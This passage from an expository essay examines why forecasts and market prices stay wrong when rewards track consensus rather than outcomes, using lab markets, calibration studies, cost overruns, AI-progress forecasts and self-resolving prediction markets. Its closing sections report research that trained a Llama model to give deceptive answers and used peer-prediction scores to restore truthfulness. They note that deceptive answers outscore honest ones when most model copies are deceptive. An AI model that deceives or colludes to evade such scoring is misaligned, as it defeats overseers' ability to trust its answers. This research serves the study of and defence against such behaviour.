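For any w above zero, the only solution is P = V, but when w = 0, every price is a solution. The weight also determines how fast an error shrinks. Suppose V is 100, the price starts at 200, and the predictors repeat the last price. With w = 0.1, the price falls to 190, then 181, and reaches 135 after ten rounds, whereas it stays at 200 with w = 0.

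Traders in Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon sessions also didn't know when trading would end, only that it would stop by period 30 and probably earlier. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being paid a predicted price from the effect of an uncertain end.

Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets*, later put both kinds of investor into one experiment. Prices were more volatile and further from fundamental value when the only investors were speculators, who traded for resale gains and never collected dividends. Mispricing also grew with the number of times the shares still had to change hands before maturity. An owner of twin shares who must sell within a month is in much the same position as these speculators.

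### Forecasters paid for matching the price

In some experiments, participants only forecast the price, and a computer trades on their forecasts. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, ran both these markets and ones in which participants traded themselves, with 294 people in groups of six. In both kinds, each share paid a dividend of 0 or 10 points per period with equal probability, and cash earned 4% interest. The fundamental value was therefore constant at 5/0.04, or 125 points. Each group played the same market for three rounds, and participants knew only that a round would last 25 to 40 periods.

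In the forecasting markets, the computer set the price at

price = 125 + (average forecast for the next period − 125)/1.04

This has the same form as the mixture above, with a weight of about 4% on the true value. If everyone had just repeated the last price, the error would have shrunk by about 4% per period, leaving a third of it after 28 periods.

But forecasters can also be right every time while the price moves further from its correct value. Suppose the price is 225, which is 100 above the correct value of 125, and everyone expects the excess to grow by 4% per period. They forecast 229 for the next period, which makes today's price 225. Next period they forecast about 233, which makes the price 229, as everyone had predicted. Participants earned 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing for an error of 10 or more, so this group would earn the maximum in every period, while anyone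 who forecast 125 would earn nothing. The reward depends on matching the consensus, as it does for a model rewarded for agreeing with itself.

Prices in the real groups went through large booms and busts instead of following such a smooth path. These swings came earlier in the later rounds but did not disappear.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber had expected bubbles to persist in the forecasting markets. They thought earlier trading experiments had turned out differently because traders were usually told what the share would pay at the end, whereas forecasters had to calculate it. The researchers therefore varied this information in both kinds of market. Some groups were told nothing explicit about the 125 points until the experiment was over, some were told after each round, and some knew from the start. The table gives average prices.

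| When participants learned the value of 125 | Forecasting, round 1 | Forecasting, round 3 | Trading, round 1 | Trading, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the experiment | 376 | 441 | 705 | 684 |
| After each round | 471 | 478 | 552 | 448 |
| Before the start | 475 | 474 | 583 | 500 |

Bubbles formed even when forecasters knew the true value. In all nine forecasting groups that knew it from the start, the average price in the third round was still at least twice that value. The final payment had no effect on forecasters' earnings, so they had no reason to use this information, even though it was true and independent of the price.

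Errors in forecasting markets don't always persist. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) ran markets for about 150 periods and found them relatively stable in the long run. Longer forecasting horizons also seem to help. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022) had some participants forecast the next period's price and others the average price over the next ten periods. Markets with only short-horizon forecasters often stayed far from fundamental value for long stretches, but a modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough for prices to converge.

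Their model predicts this, because the further ahead traders plan, the less an error in their forecasts moves the current price. The forecasts suggested a second reason. Short-horizon forecasters tended to chase the same recent trend, while long-horizon forecasters disagreed more, which made it harder for the group to settle on a wrong price.

### Traders who knew the payout and still overpaid

The trading markets are harder to explain. The experimenters bought back each share for 125 points at the end of every round, so anyone who had paid 500 for a share and kept it to the end of the round took a loss. Yet in the third round, the average share price was still at least 250 in six of the nine groups that had known about the buyback from the start.

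Kopányi-Peuker and Weber first suspected the long and uncertain horizon, and tested this in *The role of the end time in experimental asset markets* (2024) with 60 new groups of six traders, all of whom knew about the buyback. Some markets lasted exactly 15 or 30 periods, and the traders knew which. Others lasted at least 13 or 28 periods and then had a 90% chance of continuing after each further period.

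Neither the length nor the uncertainty made a significant difference. Average prices were 36 points lower with an uncertain end, but the standard error was about 50, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Even a 100-point effect would be small next to an average overpricing of more than 300. In the 15-period markets with a known end, prices averaged 459 and improved by only 2 points between the first and third rounds. Prices generally didn't crash as the end approached, so some traders were paying several hundred points for a share that would soon bring them 125 and perhaps a few small dividends.

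The amount of cash seems to matter more. Each trader began with three shares and 5,500 points in cash, nearly 15 times what the shares were worth. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber report that prices were close to fundamental value in their earlier work, where traders had much less cash.

The rules help explain why. Traders could not borrow money or sell shares short. Two of the six had enough cash to buy all 12 shares belonging to the other four at 900 points each. Once the four had sold their shares, they could not push the price down any further. This is a simpler form of the Palm problem, except that here the optimists would lose money at the end of the round. Their cash was then restored for the next round, so the loss did not reduce their influence on the price.

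For *Cash Inflow and Trading Horizon in Asset Markets*, Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2016) ran 36 markets in which the fundamental value stayed constant. Bubbles and crashes appeared only in longer markets that received new cash, so cash inflow alone does not explain them. Traders' beliefs about the fundamental value rose and fell with the bubble, and some traders had apparently begun to treat the price as evidence of what the share was worth.

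These results limit what one can conclude from Hirota and Sunder. A known end date made little difference in the 2024 experiment, so prices in Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon markets probably diverged from dividends because of how the traders were paid. But a true payoff at the end was not enough to correct prices in a market with a lot of cash, at least within three rounds.

### Shares priced too low

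Experiments with an uncertain end can also produce the opposite error. In *Pricing Indefinitely Lived Assets*, Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2023) had groups of about ten people trade a share that paid 5 points per period. After each payment, the share had a 10% chance of becoming worthless. It would pay ten times on average, so its fundamental value was 50 points.

The average price was about 40% of that, or 20 points, and it stayed low when the same people traded in a second and third market. A buyer at 20 would get her money back if the share made at least four payments, which happens 73% of the time. Traders had much less cash than in Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's markets. Their total starting cash equaled the value of the shares.

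Duffy and colleagues ran two other versions to test whether the uncertain end had lowered the price. In one, people traded for exactly ten periods, and the experimenters drew the number of dividends only afterwards. In the other, the dividends also came afterwards, but the length of trading was uncertain. Prices were fairly close to 50 in both. The price was lower in the earlier version apparently because the dividends, and the risk of losing the share, arrived one period at a time during trading.

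A cautious buyer might reasonably pay less in that case. Each period she faces a 10% risk of losing the share's remaining value, and if she lowers her price a little for each risk, the reductions compound. Duffy and colleagues measured each participant's attitude to risk with a separate set of gambles and from this estimated what the share was worth to them. The estimate was about 70% of the standard value when dividends arrived during trading and about 90% when they came afterwards. Part of the low price may therefore reflect a dislike of risk, not a mistake. But Duffy and colleagues also tried an explanation in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others, instead of disliking risk, and its estimates matched the prices in all three versions.

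Markets without a known end can price shares too high or too low, but uncertainty about the end does not seem to cause either error. The money supply better predicts which error occurs. In the 2020 working paper version of Hirota, Huber and colleagues' experiment, speculators pushed prices up when money was plentiful and down when it was scarce.

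## Forecasters who see their outcomes and stay overconfident

In the laboratory forecasting markets, participants earned money for matching the price, so knowing the true value did not help them. Weather forecasters, finance chiefs and store managers predict things that other people later measure, usually within a day, a quarter or a year. Unlike the thumbs-up ratings on ChatGPT, these measurements do not repeat the forecaster's error. Yet only some of these forecasters learn how much they know, so true outcomes alone are not enough to correct an estimate.

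### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far her probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten, and a forecaster gives the same probability every day.

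| Stated probability | Penalty on each wet day | Penalty on each dry day | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster does no better than one who says 50% every day. If the real chance of rain is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, but she can bring the second to zero by stating the real chance, so honesty gives her the best expected score. Developers can use the same score to train models on resolved questions.

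Good calibration alone is not very useful. Where it rains on 24% of days, someone who always says 24% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 80% on a fifth of the days and 10% on the rest, and sees rain at those rates, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.10.

Ten days are also too few to show that a forecaster is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% on ten days will see rain on seven or fewer of them about 7% of the time, so seven rainy days could be bad luck. Bad luck would not plausibly explain rain on only 70 days out of 100.

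### Rain and temperature in Denver

The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the service's regular forecasts and from experiments that its forecasters could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature.

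*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes one of these experiments, held at the service's Denver office. Two experienced forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's highest or lowest temperature. The temperature fell inside these ranges almost exactly as often as they had said. Their ranges were also much narrower than ones based on past weather records, so the forecasters weren't just being vague.

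Two other forecasters at the same office did the reverse task: they received ranges of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and estimated how likely the temperature was to fall inside them. Their probabilities were considerably too high, though one might have expected this task to be the more familiar, since a rain forecast also puts a probability on a fixed event. The four forecasters averaged 26 years in the job and almost six years of giving probabilities. With only two people on each task, the difference in calibration may reflect the individuals, but it suggests that good calibration on one kind of question need not carry over to a slightly different one.

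Forecasting rain offers close to ideal conditions for learning. The forecaster answers the same question every day and finds out within a day or so whether she was right, with little room to argue about whether it rained. She also states a probability. Someone who only says "possible showers" can't be wrong, so she can't find out that she is overconfident. A daily forecaster collects enough outcomes in a year to tell a true 90% from a true 70%, but someone who forecasts yearly returns would not collect enough in a career.

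### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to predict the return on the S&P 500 over the following year. The executives also gave a low and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be below the low one and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above the high one. If these odds were right, the return would land between the two figures 80% of the time. Over 40 quarterly surveys and 13,346 forecasts, it did so 36.3% of the time.

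The executives' average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. The middle 80% of historical yearly returns spans 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that.

These 13,000 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same number. Ten years of surveys contain only about ten separate yearly returns, one of them from the crash of 2008. The crash doesn't explain the result, though, since even in the calmest quarters only 59% of returns fell inside the intervals. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the data to 2017 in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found a hit rate of 24.0% for the surveys after mid-2011, worse than in the earlier surveys.

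The executives overestimated how precise their forecasts were, but they were not too optimistic about shares. Their forecasts and the actual returns both averaged about 5.0% over the whole period.

Boutros and colleagues also followed the same executives from one forecast to the next. Those whose interval missed the outcome widened their next one by an average of 2.0 points, from a starting width of 12.3. The first miss added 3.0 points, later ones added less, and the ninth added nothing. If the effect shrank evenly from 3.0 points to zero, nine misses would add 13.5 points in total and produce an interval of 25.8, still far narrower than the historical range. The quarter of executives with the worst early record widened their intervals by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the quarter with the best.

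Boutros and colleagues point out that this is roughly how a person who follows Bayes' rule would behave if she began with a firm belief that the market moves very little. Suppose she thinks yearly returns have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which was the average belief in the survey, and holds this as firmly as if she had n years of data behind it. She then sees a return 17.1 points away from her forecast, which is one standard deviation in the real record. In a standard version of the calculation, her new estimate of the variance is

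(n × 5.5² + 17.1²)/(n + 1)

Her interval widens by 34% if n is 10 and by 4% if n is 100. She is learning correctly from each outcome, but at that speed she would still not be well calibrated by the time she retired. The formula doesn't explain where such a firm belief came from, and real data can't have justified it, since anyone can look up the history of returns for free.

Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about the returns on their own companies' projects, and that their companies tended to invest and borrow more. This suggests that the overconfidence wasn't just carelessness in answering the survey, even though a finance chief probably has little to lose from a bad answer.

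Promotion may also favour overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the selection is among managers instead of estimates. Managers who reach the top have seen their boldest bets succeed, so their confidence seems justified to them.

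### Store managers who misremember their rank

A finance chief can blame a bad forecast on an unusual year, but it is harder to explain away a quarterly ranking that partly determines your pay. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who each ran one store in a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter the company ranked all the managers on profit, sales growth, service and an inspection. Each manager received the full table and discussed it with a superior. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary.

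Late in 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would land in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of the managers, 47% guessed too high and 17% too low.

That alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a manager with good reason to expect a high rank may have a bad quarter. A statistical test based only on the predictions and the results could not rule out that the managers were reasoning correctly from private information. The researchers therefore compared the predictions with what each manager's last eight results implied. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a higher rank than their history justified and 21% predicted a lower one. Managers with less than two years in the job picked the right fifth 35.7% of the time, and those with more experience did no better, at 35.2%.

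The researchers also asked managers to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. They counted an answer within ten places as accurate. Of the managers, 56% remembered a better rank than they had received and 24% remembered a worse one. On average, managers remembered their rank as more than 30 places better than it was. Those at the very top remembered accurately, but flattering errors began just below them, not only among managers at the bottom, who had the most room to err upwards.

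Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking, though the estimate is imprecise. Predictions also followed the remembered rank more closely than the real one. Huffman and colleagues think that managers' memories are biased by their wish to believe they are good at their job. The link could also run the other way, since a manager who has forgotten her rank may infer it from her high opinion of herself. In both cases, the true result no longer corrects her overconfidence within two months of the ranking.

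In a third version of the example, option A is worth 5 and the learner initially values it at 7. If she receives 5 each time but remembers it as 6, her average settles at 6, and half the error remains however many payoffs she collects.

The overconfident managers performed no worse than the others and were no more likely to leave, so their overconfidence doesn't seem to have hurt them much. Stock investors have more to lose, but The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky* reports on research in which about 900 of them remembered their past investments as better than they had been and were overconfident about future ones.

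### Cost estimates for railways, bridges and roads

Forecasters sometimes benefit from being wrong. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

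Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest mistakes would have gone in both directions and shrunk as estimators learned from them. They concluded that promoters were deliberately understating costs to get their projects approved. That doesn't quite follow, because governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest for what they offer. The approved projects would therefore overrun on average even if every estimate were honest, an effect called the optimizer's curse. But competent estimators would notice such a pattern over 70 years and allow for it, unless they had a reason not to.

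Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that the study measured overruns from an early estimate, made before the design was settled, so later changes in scope counted as errors in the estimate. They also saw no good evidence of deception. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year that overruns should be measured from the estimate at the decision to build, because the decision was based on it. They blamed the overruns on biased judgement and did not accept changes in scope as the root cause.

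The reply seems right about the baseline. A parliament that approves a railway at one price and pays another has been misinformed, even if the railway gained two extra stations along the way. But the reply doesn't settle why the estimates were low, and comparing estimates with bills can't either, because forecasters who deluded themselves and forecasters who lied would produce the same figures.

Correction depends less on the estimator's motive than on who has to deal with the overrun. A low estimate helps the estimator immediately, but the bill comes years later, often to a different official and a different government. One remedy Flyvbjerg recommends is reference class forecasting, which adjusts a new estimate based on the overruns of similar finished projects. The forecast then takes past outcomes into account without relying on the estimator's memory or goodwill.

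An outcome seems to correct a forecaster only if somebody records it, links it to the forecast, and imposes consequences for ignoring it. The final bill for a bridge is on record, but it arrives after the estimate has helped get the bridge approved.

### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

A forecasting tournament records every forecast and scores it against the result. It also resolves all its questions whatever people predicted, so it exposes underestimates as readily as overestimates, which a diner's choice of restaurants does not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute reviewed the first 38 resolved questions in 2025 and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong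 in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

On AI, the participants had expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
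| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are hardly independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. The forecasters did not underrate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that continued the current trend.

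There is only partial evidence on whether they learned from this. It comes from a newer panel that the institute surveys every month, so it doesn't show whether the people who misjudged the 2022 questions changed their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and the following spring when asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the superforecasters, who as a group had been further off in the tournament, moved more. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one.

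The panel's forecasts moved in the right direction, but not far enough. In late 2025, after the review had come out, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The measure is noisy, however. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had together solved three.

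In a survey the following spring, the median expert expected the best model to manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Other forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. On a set of extremely hard maths problems, for example, forecasters predicted a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on a test of computer-security skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most,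 experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Part of the difficulty is that the pace of AI progress keeps changing. Denver's weather is much the same from year to year, so a forecaster there can correct directly for last year's errors. Someone who learns that she was too cautious about AI in 2025 still has to guess whether the same correction suits 2030. The tournament's three years of outcomes were even less help in judging whose long-term forecasts to trust, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

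## Prediction markets with distant outcomes or none

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 2100, and few forecasters would wait that long for a reward. Prediction markets have the same problem, because they need an outcome to determine which traders to pay. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who gives the event a 30% chance should be willing to pay up to 30 cents. If she thinks the price is too high, she can buy the opposite contract, usually called "No", which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The two prices add up to about $1. At settlement the losers' money goes to the winners, regardless of earlier prices.

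### The cost of correcting a small error

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in the next three years, and the contract on it trades at 5 cents. To bet against it, a trader buys No for 95 cents. No is worth 98 cents on average, so her expected profit is 3 cents, or about 1% a year. Her 95 cents would grow to 106.9 cents in a savings account at 4%. Even if she were certain that the event wouldn't happen, the contract would pay her only 100 cents, so she leaves the price alone.

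At 4% interest over three years, she would buy No only below 98/1.04³, or 87.1 cents, so the original contract would have to cost more than 12.9 cents. She would buy the original contract only below 2/1.04³, or 1.8 cents. The range of prices at which she would buy neither widens as the wait gets longer.

| Time to settlement | Prices that a trader who knows the true 2% would leave alone |
|---|---|
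| One month | 2.0 to 2.3 cents |
| One year | 1.9 to 5.8 cents |
| Three years | 1.8 to 12.9 cents |
| Ten years | 1.4 to 33.8 cents |

The price of a bet on an unlikely event can stay too high more easily than too low, because betting against the event ties up far more money than betting on it. A trader who bets against it could sell early if the price fell, but, as with twin shares, nothing forces the price to fall before the settlement date.

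### Prices far from settlement

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) includes this cost in a model of a whole market. The model predicts that unlikely events will be overpriced and likely ones underpriced, and that both errors will grow with the time to settlement. Page and Clemen tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. The table shows how often events happened when their contracts traded at each of two prices.

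| Price | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The errors were larger in trades made more than 100 days before settlement, as the model predicts. That doesn't prove that tied-up money caused them, because traders also learn more as an event approaches, and people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Under the model, nobody should trade at extreme prices a year ahead, yet some people did. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

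They also checked whether anyone could have profited from the errors. In the later half of the data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it earned an average of 9.55%, ignoring the wait for contracts to resolve. That wait would have cancelled the whole gain for a trader who wanted a 25% annual return. Since 25% is a high return to require, either Intrade's traders were very impatient or they missed an opportunity.

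Other studies have reported more favorable results for prediction markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the evidence on their calibration as broadly positive but mixed, and cites one study that found US election markets reasonably calibrated except at extreme probabilities.

### Interest on open positions

An exchange can remove much of the cost of locking up money by paying interest on the money in its contracts. Intrade did this for balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen think the interest may have been too low or reached too few people. A skilled trader who makes 2% on each short bet earns more than 10% from five in a row, so a bank's rate wouldn't tempt her to lock up her money for a year.

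Kalshi, a newer exchange, pays interest on customers' money even while it is held in contracts, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* reported. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* gives the rate as 3.25%. At that rate, a trader in the three-year example who could get 4% elsewhere would give up about 2.3 cents of interest instead of 11.9, so her expected profit of 3 cents would make the trade just barely worthwhile.

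Polymarket pays 4% a year on selected contracts and says it aims to keep long-term prices accurate. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, the contracts include ones on the 2028 US presidential election and the leadership of countries such as Russia and China. The exchange funds the payments itself and can change the rate at any time, so a trader can't count on three years of interest when she buys.

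It is harder to tell whether the interest has made prices more accurate. Quantcha reports that a contract on the Seattle Seahawks, an American football team, traded 25 to 30 times as heavily on Kalshi as on Polymarket, which paid no interest on it. But the two exchanges have different customers, and heavier trading doesn't show that prices are better calibrated. A better test would compare the calibration of similar long-dated contracts with and without interest.

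### Paying traders without an outcome

Paying traders interest can't help if no outcome will ever arrive. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, give the example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election without Russian interference. A market could instead pay traders according to its own closing price, but they would then have to guess what other traders will believe, as in Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon markets.

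Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a more careful design:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with her own private information, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last k participants receive a flat fee.
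4. Everyone else receives a payment based on the final report.

If r is the final probability, q the participant's report and q′ the report just before hers, the payment is

r · log(q/q′) + (1 − r) · log((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

A participant's payoff is the difference between two cross-entropies, which measure how badly one set of probabilities matches another. The payoff is positive if her report moved the market closer to the final report and negative if it moved the market away. Suppose the market stands at 50% and ends at 80%. A report of 70% earns 0.17, a report of 80% earns 0.19, and a report of 30% loses 0.34. In a market with a real outcome, r would be 1 or 0. Here r is the final participant's report, which is used in place of the outcome because she has seen everyone else's reports.

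### Why the last participants get a flat fee

A participant can profit from lying if only one other report follows hers. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler payment, r · log q + (1 − r) · log(1 − q), which rewards agreement, and rewards it more when both reports are close to certain. The first participant's information implies a probability of 49%, though different information could have led her to 99%. The second participant knows almost nothing, so she roughly repeats the first report. If the first participant honestly reports 49%, she earns −0.693. If she claims 99%, the second participant believes her and reports about 99% too, and the first participant earns −0.055.

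The remedy is to put enough well-informed people between her and the final report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her influence on the final report, as she expects it, is at most

¼ · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) · (1 − δ)ᵏ

where η is the lowest probability of any piece of information a participant might receive, and δ measures how much the least informative participant knows. If each participant has a clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later participants are enough to keep her influence below one percentage point. With clues that are right 60% of the time, the formula requires 149, and at 55% it requires 461. The design therefore needs the largest crowds for the questions about which people know least.

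The proof that honesty pays relies on five assumptions:

- Participants are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same prior probabilities and all know it.
- Different information leads to different beliefs, so others can work out what a participant knows from her report.
- Once the truth is given, one participant's information says nothing more about another's.
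- Everyone knows at least a little, and nobody's information is decisive.

Most theory about ordinary prediction markets also uses the first four assumptions. Under all five, a participant who expects everyone else to be honest gains nothing by lying. To make lying strictly worse than honesty, the organiser has to know how finely participants' information varies. Without that knowledge, the organiser can still choose k to keep the possible gain from lying below any chosen limit, which makes honesty approximately the best policy.

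Other patterns besides honesty are also stable. Everyone could report the same number regardless of what they know, but then no one after the first participant would earn anything. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no", which would pay as much as honest reporting. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such a swap very unlikely because it would take remarkable coordination.

### Manipulators

If a manipulator pushes an ordinary $1 contract to 90 cents when the event has a 50% chance, anyone who bets against her can expect to make 40 cents. This incentive doesn't always correct the price quickly. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, but payouts there still depended on the election result. In a market that pays according to its own closing price, traders who bet against a manipulator lose money if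 she can hold the price up until the end, so honest traders have no dependable reason to bet against her.

The formal design makes manipulation harder because each person reports only once and the random end prevents anyone from timing a last-minute report. But the proof assumes that people want the largest payment, so it doesn't cover someone who would pay to make a policy look good. It also covers only the case where one person deviates while everyone else is honest.

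Later participants in the model believe any plausible false report, so each lie counts as a genuine clue. Suppose honest participants have clues that are right 70% of the time, while manipulators always claim to have a clue pointing the wrong way. Most reported clues will still be right if manipulators make up less than 1 − 1/(2 × 0.7), or 29%, of participants. If honest clues are right only 55% of the time, the threshold falls to 9%. A manipulator may also report last, which would happen about one time in ten if one participant in ten were a manipulator. Averaging several late reports, as Srinivasan and colleagues recommend, would limit that damage. The design can withstand a few manipulators when honest participants are well informed, but not an organised group on an obscure question.

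### Six traders and an urn

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested the simpler kind of market, which pays according to its closing price. They thought it might work because the question is the only thing all traders can expect each other to notice, so everyone would answer it honestly by convention.

Six people took part in ten rounds. In each round, three traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one, and both groups traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from the same virtual urn. Participants saw the results of five random draws, one a minute, and the market closed at an unannounced moment one to two minutes after the last draw.

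The average squared error of the closing prices was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

The experiment shows that a market without an outcome can produce sensible prices, at least for a few minutes. It was too small to establish that markets with and without outcomes perform equally well, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say. The instructions told traders that the closing price represented the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged them to take the question at face value. Only four of the six traders could clearly explain afterwards how the payments differed. Nobody had a reason to manipulate the price, and random draws from an urn gave the traders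 unbiased evidence, which people rarely have about a distant or imaginary event.

### Peer prediction for language models

Srinivasan and colleagues' market is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Researchers have begun to use such methods on language models, where they could replace a judge when no answer key exists. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer:

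score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the first answer doubles the probability the expert gives to the second, the score is log 2, or 0.69. The idea is that an answer from a model that understands the problem can reveal a lot about what others will write, including their mistakes, while an evasive or misleading answer reveals less.

Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less.

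Small experts often worked better than large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of −0.16 with whether individual answers were correct, compared with +0.19 for a half-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve a problem depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score. They also point out that correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

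*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a related score based on mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When a model distorts what it knows, its answer can lose this information but cannot gain any. In tests with deliberately manipulated answers, the method ranked a faithful pair of answers above a problematic one more than 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for language-model judges. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) bases its reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a score from the same family that favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

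### A bias that everyone shares

These methods can penalise a model that distorts what it knows, but they work less well when most of the models are wrong in the same way. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model and a 7-billion-parameter expert. Honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Their theory allows participants to have different prior beliefs if the group is large and varied, but it doesn't cover collusion.

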